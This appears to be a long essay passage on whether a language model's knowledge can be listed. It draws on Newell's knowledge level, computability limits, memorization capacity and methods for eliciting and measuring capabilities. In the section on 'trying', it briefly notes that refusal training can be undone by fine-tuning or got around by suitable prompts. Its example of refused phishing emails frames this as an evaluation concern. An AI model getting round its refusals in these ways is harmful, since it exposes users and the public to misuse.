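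## Whether the knowledge of a system that generalizes can be listed at all

Better prompts and longer crawls find more of what a model knows, but they may not bring anyone closer to a complete list. Allen Newell (1980) argued in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, that no complete list exists for a reasonably intelligent system.

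### Newell's infinite table

People often predict what someone will do from what she wants and what she knows. If she wants to meet a friend at a restaurant and knows where it is, she will go there. Newell turned this into a rule, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. He then defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to it to predict its actual behaviour from the rule. This definition doesn't specify how the agent stores knowledge, so it is closer to the dispositional account of belief than to the representational one.

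His argument then takes these steps:

1. Knowledge is whatever explains an agent's choices, given its goals.
2. If an agent can act on some truth about the world, its knowledge has to include that truth.
3. A reasonably intelligent agent can act on an unbounded number of truths, even about a small part of the world.
4. A table with an entry for every piece of its knowledge would therefore be infinite.
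5. No agent can store such a table, so it has to generate the entries as it needs them.

Newell's example for the third step is a chess position. A player can ask whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can do so next move, and whether it can do so if the bishop moves or if the rook is ever taken. A player who wants to win might act on the answer to any of these, and Newell thought there was no limit to how many one could ask. He added that a simple procedure for generating answers would produce mostly uninteresting ones. An intelligent agent generates the few that matter for what it is doing.

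The obvious objection is that the agent and the chess position are both finite, so neither can contain an unbounded number of anything. Newell replied that an observer who knows only the agent's goals and surroundings can't say in advance where its knowledge stops. To work out what the agent might know about the position, the observer has to consider what he could find out about it himself, and he can't put a limit on that either. Newell conceded that an observer with a model of the agent's internal processes might be able to predict which truths the agent would come up with.

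This reply shows only that an observer can't find the limit from outside, but the argument needs there to be no limit. Chess has a finite number of positions, each with a finite number of legal moves, so a table of which moves serve the goal of winning would be enormous but finite, even though people could go on forever stating reasons for the moves. The concession also matters more for language models than it did for people, because a model's developer has the weights and the code that runs them, while nobody has an exact model of a human player's internal processes.

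### What the knowledge level leaves out

Newell called the description of an agent in terms of its knowledge "radically incomplete", meaning that it may fail to predict whole ranges of behaviour. He illustrated this with a story by Frank Stockton in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival. She signals to her lover which door to open. We can know everything she knows and still not know which door she chose, because she wants him to live but doesn't want the rival to have him.

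The description can also fail when an agent has a single goal. According to Newell, it is poor at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, but good at predicting that she can find her own bedroom. He similarly defended treating knowledge as closed under logical consequence, the assumption that leads to logical omniscience, as a useful approximation in everyday cases, though he accepted that it was false of people.

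Learning causes a further difficulty. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, the computer scientist Dietterich asked whether one could predict what a program will learn from what it already knows and the new information it receives. He considered ID3, a program that learns to classify objects from examples. Suppose that every object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square. ID3 first learns that a small red square is pretty, and then classifies every object as pretty. After learning that a large black square is ugly, it classifies all red objects as pretty and all black ones as ugly.

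The rule that small objects are pretty and large ones ugly would have fitted the two examples equally well. There are eight kinds of object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into pretty and ugly, and the two examples rule out all but 64. Logic alone doesn't determine which of these ID3 will produce, so to predict that we have to look inside the program. It is biased towards the smallest decision tree that fits the examples, but even that doesn't explain why it used colour and not size, since the two trees are equally small. Dietterich concludes that programs that make such inductive leaps are not predictable at the knowledge level.

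A language model makes an inductive leap whenever it answers a question that its training text doesn't settle. The text is compatible with a vast number of ways to answer such questions, and which one the model learns depends on the design of the network, the training procedure and the random starting values of the weights. So even a complete list of the facts in the training data, together with everything that follows from them, would not be enough to predict the model's answer in a new case.

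This doesn't rule out describing a model once its training is over. After ID3 has seen both examples, two short rules describe its classifications perfectly. But a language model can pick up patterns from its prompt without changing its weights. If we put the two examples in a prompt and ask about a large red circle, the model has to go by colour or by size, or refuse to choose. To predict its answer, an inventory would have to record how the model tends to generalize, which is neither a stored fact nor a consequence of stored facts.

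### A finite table that nobody could write

People who say a model's knowledge cannot be listed may mean that the list is finite but far too long to write, that no procedure could complete it, or that no list is shorter than the model. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length has a finite number of possible inputs. If its weights are also fixed, each input always produces the same probabilities for the next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) therefore describes such a model as a finite-state Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite set of states with fixed probabilities. Each state is one possible input, and adding a token moves the system to the next state.

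We can count the rows of the table. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

prompts of full length. Shorter prompts add only about a thousandth of one percent to the total. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and prompts of just 16 tokens are already that numerous. Current models accept far more than 1,000 tokens. At a million positions, the number of prompts is 10⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

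Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a table of only the sensible ones would still be unmanageably large. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of sensible prompts as roughly T × bᴷ⁻¹, where T is the size of the vocabulary, K is the number of positions, and b is the number of tokens that could reasonably come next. For 1,000 positions, this gives 10¹⁰⁰⁴ prompts if b is 10, and about 5 × 10³⁰⁵ if b is only 2.

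Newell accepted that agents with finite knowledge could exist but thought they would be extremely limited. Strictly speaking, every language model that reads a limited input is such an agent, and some have solved open mathematical problems. His table may have seemed infinite because it was too large for anyone to write out or survey.

The finite table, with its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows, has one theoretical use. Someone who had it could show that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model give 1874 as Marta Ruehl's birth year with a probability above 50%. Under the stated conditions, this would prove absence, which crawls and samples can't do. But the table would not separate known answers from guesses or show whether a prompt had supplied the answer, so its maker would still have to choose a test of knowing.

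### When memory has no limit

The count depends on the limit on the model's input. A model that reads only texts of bounded length and has no randomness in its output is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) got around this limit by connecting a 540-billion-parameter Google model to an external memory that it could read from and write to. With a suitable set of prompts and no change to the weights, the combined system could carry out every step of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The model still reads only a short text at each step, but the memory can grow without limit.

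One could object that the scaffold did some of the computation, because ordinary code had to interpret the model's output and find the right place in memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) answers this objection by removing the external memory. A model that can keep writing indefinitely can use its own earlier text as memory, and the proof reduces a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules for adding symbols to that text. Each rule depends on two symbols, so the model only needs to apply each rule correctly whenever it comes up.

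No general method can predict everything that such a system will do. The reason is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose we had a checker, a program that always reports correctly whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. We could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the checker reports that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops.

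Now we give the contrary program its own text as input. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and if the checker predicts that the program will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

Suppose we prompt a language model with unlimited memory to simulate a program and to write "DONE" if the program stops. A general method for telling whether the model will ever write "DONE" would also tell us whether any given program stops, and no general method can do that. Many individual cases are easy, but some depend on unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, we could have the model test even numbers above 2, one after another, and write "DONE" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number, so we would have to know whether the conjecture is true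 to know whether "DONE" belongs on a list of the system's outputs.

The outputs that do occur could still be listed. Someone could run every one-token prompt for one step, then every prompt of up to two tokens for two steps, and so on, writing down each output as it appears. Each round is finite because it limits both prompt length and the number of steps. Every output the system produces would eventually be listed, but in general nobody could tell when the list was complete. The crawls that were still finding names after 96 hours left researchers in a similar position, although for a less fundamental reason.

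This affects what it means for a model not to know something. Dietterich, following a remark of Newell's, proposes that a program lacks some knowledge only if it would never act on it, no matter how much computation it did. For a simple program, we can often check this by reading the code. For a model with unlimited memory, no method can settle it in every case, because the halting problem is undecidable. Adding a limit on time or tokens to the definition avoids this problem, but then whether a model counts as not knowing something depends on the limit.

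These proofs do not show that models have infinite knowledge, because most of the unpredictable output comes from the program in the prompt. If someone loaded a chess program into Qiu and colleagues' hand-built transformer, for example, the chess moves would come from that program. Real memory is also finite. A deterministic system with 1,000 bytes of memory has at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, so it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps. In principle, somebody could therefore answer the question for a real system, but not in any practical amount of time.

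### The weights as an inventory

If the table's length is the only difficulty, the model's weights are a much shorter description of the same behaviour. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Together with a fairly short program that runs the network, they determine every row of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰-row table, and so everything the model can do without outside help.

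The file of weights is finite and complete, and developers of open models regularly publish such files. But it isn't an inventory in the sense used here, because it has no items and no test of whether a given item is included. To find out whether it contains Ruehl's birth year, we have to run the model and ask it, which raises the same questions about prompts, samples and tools.

Newell's account partly explains this. He held that knowledge requires both data structures and the processes that use them, and that it "can never be actually in hand". For pictures and ordinary language, he thought researchers had the structures but didn't know the processes people use to get knowledge from them. For a language model, we have complete copies of both, but we still can't read the result as a list of facts. We can run the processes to generate any single answer, but that doesn't give us an overview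 of all the answers.

The file containing a language model's weights is not the shortest complete description of what the model knows. In a part of their *Physics of Language Models* series on storage, Allen-Zhu and Li found that they could halve the file by reducing the precision of trained weights to 8 bits each, without losing any stored facts. Nobody has shown that the weights are the shortest description in any other sense, so we can't conclude on that basis that no list can replace them.

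Another obstacle to finding the shortest possible description is that no procedure can compute its length in general, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*. Proving that a description is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might never stop, so the halting problem applies again. Compressing the weights can show that a shorter description exists, but failing to compress them further doesn't prove that the shortest one has been found.

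### How much fits into eight billion weights

Measuring how much information a model stores gives a better idea of what a list of its knowledge might look like. Allen-Zhu and Li did this by training models on facts about invented people, whose birth dates, employers and other details they chose at random. Because the details were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

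Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and no patterns for a model to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained model's help, and counted that reduction as what the model had memorized. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on how much the model could memorize, since better training might have increased it.

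Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to small two-layer transformers that had to learn random labels. They got only 0.785 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimates give these totals:

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 6.3 billion bits (0.8 GB) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 8 billion bits (1 GB) |
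| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) |

These totals are extrapolations. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had about 20 million parameters, one four-hundredth of 8 billion. Real training text also conveys facts much less efficiently than invented biographies do. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, models stored only a twentieth as much about facts they saw 100 times. Labelling the useful text with its source, such as the name of a website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

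Still, all four totals are a few gigabytes or less, so length is no obstacle to listing a model's stored facts, and the list could be much shorter than the model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though this rests on a rough guess about how many bits of knowledge those texts contain. The second GPTKB crawl collected 100 million triples. Sixteen billion bits would allow 160 bits for each triple, and a birth year in a known century takes fewer than 7.

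The consequences of stored facts can far outnumber the facts themselves. If the whole 16 billion bits were birth years from a single century, at 6.64 bits each and with no space for the names, there would be about 2.4 billion of them. They would determine who was older in about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ pairs of people. Even at one bit per answer, a list of these comparisons would fill about 360 million gigabytes, though all of them can be worked out from the 2 gigabytes of birth years.

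A model can also replace stored answers with something more compact. Song and Ye trained their models on division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. They trained the models on half of the 12,656 division problems for the prime 113 and tested them on the other half.

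Storing the answers to the training half would take about 43,000 bits by their measure, and storing all the answers about 87,000. The smallest models that were nearly perfect on both halves had slightly too little capacity to store even the training answers, so they must have learned a method of dividing, or something close to one, that takes less space than the answers.

Researchers disagree about when models begin to generalize. Morris and colleagues found that on ordinary text, models began to generalize once they had no more room to memorize, and suggest that a lack of space forces models to share information between examples. Song and Ye found that some of their models generalized immediately, even with plenty of room to memorize the training examples. They think generalization depends on whether a model learns the general method faster than it learns the individual answers. Either way,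 the bits in a model don't divide neatly into facts, and we can't determine how many items an inventory should have by counting bits.

### A core of facts and rules

The best reply to Newell is that nobody needs the infinite table. We could list a finite core of facts and the rules the model uses to draw conclusions, and readers could work out the rest. An inventory of arithmetic would contain a few rules and no sums. An inventory of the 1,000 composers would contain 1,000 birth years and the rule that whoever was born earlier is older, instead of 499,500 comparisons.

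Some programs do work like this. Dietterich gives the example of Prolog, a programming language in which one writes facts and rules and then asks questions. If we enter that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and then ask whether Socrates is mortal, Prolog returns "yes". If we ask the same about Homer, it returns "no", which means only that it can't derive that Homer is mortal. Once we add that Homer is a man, it returns "yes". In such simple cases, the facts and rules we entered are a complete inventory, and anyone who reads them can predict every answer.

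Some evidence also suggests that language models store facts and skills differently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a model has to store an arbitrary fact in full, whereas better training can pack skills such as reasoning into fewer weights. For example, even if we know that a university was founded in the last 500 years, storing its founding year takes about 9 bits, and no training method can reduce that.

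Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, leaving out any that a model could answer by applying a rule. Across 100 open models, Li found no statistically significant improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. If facts had become as compressible as skills, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The study is one company researcher's work, and Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which may exaggerate the link between size and knowledge. But if Li is right, a model has a core of arbitrary facts that no set of rules could replace, and these facts would be the part of its knowledge most worth listing.

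The rules are harder to list than the facts. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept a simple conclusion about a triangle. The tortoise accepts these two statements:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise refuses to accept Z until Achilles writes down the rule that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this down as C. The tortoise accepts A, B and C but still not Z, and asks for another rule, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles can go on adding rules forever without the tortoise having to accept Z.

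Carroll's regress shows that listing a rule has no effect unless something applies it. Prolog avoids the regress because a program applies the rules, so nobody has to write a further rule for using them. A reader of the inventory can apply its rules too, but might reach conclusions that the model would not have reached. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented people, models knew everyone's major and how lucky each major was, but did hardly better than chance when they had to compare two people directly. A reader of an inventory that listed those facts and the rule for comparing numbers would have predicted that the models would answer every question correctly.

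We can avoid this problem by listing a rule only if the model reliably applies it under stated conditions. We then have to test at least a sample of the rule's consequences, so the inventory no longer consists only of a core.

It also assumes that someone can state the rule. Schwitzgebel's driver could not explain how she steers into her driveway, and a model's rules may be even harder to put into words. A model's guess about a composer's birthplace may depend on her name, her teachers, the language of her songs and dozens of other clues, each of which shifts the probabilities a little. Just 30 clues, each either present or absent, can combine in over a billion ways. The sentence "Austrian composers were often born in Vienna" is true but would predict few of the model's probabilities. An accurate statement of the rule might be nearly as long as the part of the network that computes it. The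 claim that no list is shorter than the model is most plausible for rules like this, though nobody can prove it.

Researchers can sometimes find the rule a network follows by looking inside it. Song and Ye cite earlier work that traced how small transformers do modular addition and found circuits that represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. Nobody had stated the rule these models followed until researchers worked it out. But modular addition is a tiny, exact task that mathematicians already understood, so researchers could recognize the method when they found it. It isn't clear that a model's way of guessing birthplaces can be summarized in a comparable way.

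Inferring a rule from a model's answers is risky as well, because the inventory-maker, like ID3, has to generalize from examples. If a model calls a small red square pretty and a large black square ugly, we can't tell whether it goes by colour or by size. If there were only eight kinds of object, we could test them all and write down the complete rule. But we can test only a sample of the possible questions in English, and several rules will always fit the answers while disagreeing about the untested cases.

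A core of facts and rules therefore works best for a narrow subject with exact rules that the model applies reliably. Comparing majors is such a subject if the model is allowed to write before it answers. A list of the majors, a table of how lucky each one is and a single rule would then predict nearly all of its answers.

Chess also has exact rules, which take up a few pages. Together with the position, they determine the answer to every question Newell asked about the queen and the pawn. Every competent player, from beginner to grandmaster, knows these rules, so a list of the rules and the position would give all of them the same inventory.

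## Describing what can be drawn out of a model instead of listing what it knows

We can describe a language model by recording how often it succeeds at a kind of task under stated conditions. Chess players describe the difference between a beginner and a grandmaster in the same way, by recording how often each wins, against which opponents and with how much time to think.

### A success rate with its conditions attached

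In place of "the model knows X", each entry in such a description gives a value of this function:

success rate = S(T; p, n, u, a)

T is a kind of task and the rule for scoring it; p is the prompt, including how long the model may reason; n is the number of attempts and how they are combined; u is the tools; and a is the information that any further training adds.

A list of known facts is a special case of this function. Whoever makes the list takes one question as T, picks one set of conditions, chooses a threshold such as 50%, and writes down the fact, but not the value of S, if S is above the threshold.

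Here is one entry for an imaginary model, with invented numbers. The task is to give the exact birth year of a composer in an encyclopedia that covers 10,000 composers. For each row, the tester drew a new random sample of 400 composers.

| Prompt | Attempts | Tools | Added by training | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1 | None | Nothing | 52% |
| Question, then reasoning | 1 | None | Nothing | 64% |
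| Question, then reasoning | 10, most common answer | None | Nothing | 67% |
| Question, then reasoning | 10, any correct answer | None | Nothing | 81% |
| Bare question | 1 | Web search | Nothing | 97% |
| Bare question | 1 | None | Birth years of 500 other composers | 63% |

With samples of this size, each rate has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, so a reader could predict that the model will correctly answer between 47% and 57% of bare questions about the encyclopedia's composers. Reasoning adds 12 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and the improvement must come from the model because the tester supplied no dates. The fine-tuning row supports a similar conclusion, because the added birth years belong to composers who were not in the test.

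The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that knew only the decade of each composer's birth and guessed a year from it at random would be right at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. The web search row is a good guide to what a customer with a search tool will get, but not to what is in the weights.

The entry does not show whether the model knows Marta Ruehl's birth year. A reader also cannot use it to infer the success rate for composers too obscure for the encyclopedia, for reasoning combined with web search, or for a better prompt that nobody has tried.

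Like the dispositional account of belief, this kind of description makes no claim about what is inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's demanding view that a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper argues that researchers can talk about capabilities without showing that these conditions hold, as long as this helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

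### What it means for a model to "try"

A model can give the right answer without doing the task. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use this example against what they take to be the usual view among researchers, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions.

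Their own proposal comes from a long philosophical tradition about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, so the proposal does not assume that models have intentions. For example, a model can add if, under some background conditions, it reliably gets the sum right whenever its output is directed at adding.

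To test whether an output is directed at the task, an evaluator can change the input in two ways. Changing the problem to 24 + 34 should change the answer, while rewording it as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model with instructions to say 57 fails because it gives the same answer to the new problem. A model with instructions to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails because its answer may change when only the wording does. (The evaluator has to choose changes that affect the right answer, since 24 + 33 is a new problem with the same sum.)

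Researchers already use tests of this kind. Harding and Sharadin cite work on whether BERT could identify when one sentence follows from others. BERT did well on standard tests, largely by using simple rules such as labeling any conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

The definition also needs a boundary between the model and its background conditions. For a person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, the conditions include lighting and viewing time, so he may fail in poor light and still have the ability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and count the prompt, the sampling method, the company's standing instructions and any filters as background conditions. They regard this boundary as a convention, and suggest treating whatever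 stays the same in every test as part of the model. By that rule, the two harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra were background conditions, because ARC Prize varied them.

An evaluator following this procedure would first choose a test of whether the model is trying. She would then give the model many problems under several sets of conditions, discard every output that fails the test, and calculate the success rate on the rest for each set. The model has the capability if this rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions.

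If we count only successes that come from trying, the overall rate has two parts:

success rate = (share of problems the model tries) × (success rate when it tries)

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for phishing emails and writes convincing emails for four of the other five. Its overall success rate is 4%, but its success rate on the requests it doesn't refuse is 80%. The 4% better predicts what an ordinary user will see, while the 80% matters more to someone worried about a criminal who gets around the refusals.

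Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain the effects of different prompting and training methods. Worked examples in a prompt help get a model to try the intended task rather than another, while writing out its reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests, and this mostly reduces how often the models try to do what was asked in such cases. Harding and Sharadin think the models usually keep the ability, since this training changes the weights relatively little, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it.

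*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a harmless example in which three models had learned to produce solutions that don't rely on ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, but did not do so under standard prompts. When researchers explicitly asked for such solutions, the models produced them 80% to 87% of the time. According to the paper, these figures only confirm that the models have the ability, because the researchers did not design that part of the study to estimate frequencies.

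Harding and Sharadin define a model by its weights, so on their account fine-tuning strictly produces a new model. They still accept that learning a task with very little further training is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation required. Donoway and colleagues measure the bits that training adds, which are a better guide to how much of the ability came from the training.

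Discarding outputs is the weakest step in the procedure, at least for factual questions. Faghih and colleagues found that models often change their answers when the wording changes, and many of those answers would count under the test as cases of not trying. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 50 of 100 questions, 45 of them right, and unstable answers to the other 50. An evaluator who discards the unstable answers will report a success rate of 90%, although the model reliably answers only 45 of the 100 questions correctly. Harding and Sharadin do warn against claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of problems. An entry should therefore include the number of outputs the evaluator discarded.

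### Conditions that change the ability they test

Philosophers have found cases in which something would respond in a certain way but isn't disposed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility, the disposition to break when struck, as a typical disposition. A thing that would break if struck isn't necessarily fragile beforehand, because the strike itself might make it fragile.

*Minkish dispositions* recounts the classic example, which is from C. B. Martin. A dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, yet until then it is dead. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis describes the general problem that the stimulus itself may give a thing the disposition we were testing for.

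If a test includes fine-tuning a language model on Ruehl's biography, it can create the knowledge it finds. A prompt that explains a new game has the same effect while the explanation stays in the text. Recording what the training or prompt added doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers discount the result.

An electro-fink can also work in reverse, by making a live wire dead whenever something touches it. A company could do much the same by sending every question about explosives to a weaker model. Testing the product on those questions would then show nothing about what the stronger model can do. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case, a filter that blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the ability to produce them in that product. Similarly, someone who can break vases can't break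 one wrapped in enough padding.

A model that never tries is harder for their account to handle. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that the training removed the ability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised this objection for people, with the example of someone with a pathological aversion to red candy who would take a piece if he tried, but can't bring himself to try.

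One fix is to require that the ability be reachable through a practically available action. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. This gives the right result for the model that never writes hate speech, but it needs a threshold, because models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

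Some philosophers now say that an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying. Vetter and Jaster show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this view has some of the same problems as the older one.

The philosopher Simon Kittle defines an ability by a stimulus, a response and a set of circumstances, so different circumstances give a different ability. Someone who can walk, for example, can't walk in every situation. On this view, each row of the composer table describes a separate ability, so we don't have to ask which row shows the model's real ability.

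But no row can list every circumstance. John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence research, observed that crossing a river in a rowing boat requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and that people can always think of more requirements. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the software that ran the test, because anyone who runs it again will reproduce many conditions that nobody thought to write down.

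### Letting a model propose the tasks

Someone also has to decide which kinds of task to include. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) starts from general categories and divides language models' abilities into 14 domains, such as perception and attention, and 91 narrower skills. A scheme like this makes it easy to see which areas nobody has tested, but it can omit skills its makers did not think of.

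Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model propose tasks for another. They call the proposing model the scientist and the tested model the subject. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Show the scientist a random selection of earlier tasks. The collection starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. Ask it to write a new kind of task as a program, with specific problems, instructions for the subject and a method of scoring.
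3. Have it compare the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks, and discard the proposal if it isn't interestingly new.
4. Have the subject attempt the task several times, and add the task and the results to the collection.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task, at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

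Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One of the published successes also looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views, but read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view only five, so no object fits both. Lu and colleagues present GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

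After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that they had not found all of GPT-4o's capabilities. When they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many combined several fields, such as biology and quantum physics.

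GPT-4o was the subject both times, so its abilities don't explain why one run produced more than twice as many tasks as the other. The totals depend on how inventive the scientist is and how strictly it judges novelty. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist gave similar collections of tasks, but their similarity isn't evidence of full coverage, because Claude found kinds of task that GPT-4o had missed.

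### Dividing a task by its conditions or its steps

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across structured test conditions. To distinguish kinds of task more precisely, it sorts test questions into groups called slices, using four features: the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. A slice can include questions from different tests, and a single test can contain many slices.

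After further training, one model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14. The score fell because the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, and the scoring method couldn't handle the extra text. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. With that signal restored and the same training data, the model scored 66.44, higher than before the further training. An inventory with a single entry for "reasoning", based on the lower score, would have wrongly recorded a loss of ability.

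Li, Yuan and Xu also traced a model's weakness in mathematics to particular combinations of operations and chose training examples to address them. The model was tested on two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and a problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 128 attempts. Before the training, the model solved two problems from one year and none from the other. Afterward, it solved eight from each. This is real progress on that measure, but one success in 128 attempts is hardly a stable pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve three or four of a year's 30 problems by the same measure.

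Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, instead divide a task into steps. A model that gives the wrong total for the dice in a picture may be bad at adding or may have misread one of the dice. To tell these apart, they measure how often a model succeeds at a step X when its prerequisites, the earlier steps it depends on, are in a state a:

Cap(X; a) = P(the model solves X, with its prerequisites in state a)

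Hu, Potetz and colleagues tested 12 models that accept images, using more than 33,000 questions on ten tasks that they divided into 46 steps. When a step depends on earlier ones, the prompt gives the model the correct answers to those earlier steps, gives it incorrect answers, or leaves the model to work them out. This table gives the average success rates for these dependent steps.

| Kind of step | Without help | With correct earlier answers |
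|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% |

When the models weren't given correct answers to earlier steps, they did worst on cognitive steps, which require reasoning. When they were given those answers, they did better on cognitive steps than on spatial or temporal ones. Mistakes in earlier steps explained about half of the apparent weakness in reasoning. Supplying only the most useful earlier answer gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them.

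Hu, Potetz and colleagues define a model's intrinsic capability on a step as its success rate when the prompt supplies correct answers to the earlier steps. If the prompt states the number on every die, the model only has to add them, so "intrinsic" capability depends on how researchers divide the task. In the same experiment, incorrect earlier answers improved the results of 10 of the 12 models on cognitive steps but made all 12 worse on perception and spatial steps. The incorrect answers were random, so the improvement probably came from seeing how to break the problem into steps.

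### The complaints against lists apply here too

Newell's argument that an agent can act on an unbounded number of truths is also a problem for descriptions of what can be drawn out of a model, because people can always think of another task. There is also no natural way to weight the tasks. If a model succeeds at 80% of puzzles and 40% of legal questions, its overall score is 76% on a collection of 900 puzzles and 100 legal questions, but 44% on a collection of 100 puzzles and 900 legal questions. We can report the two rates separately, or weight tasks by how often they come up in a particular use. With use-based weights, a law firm and a puzzle magazine could correctly give the same model different overall scores.

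The conclusion that a model can't do something can also go out of date when elicitation improves. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with another harness than with the Standard one, though its Standard score remains accurate for that harness. A good description therefore records failures together with the methods testers tried and when they tried them.

Scoring rules can change the result even when the tests and outputs stay the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It isn't how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

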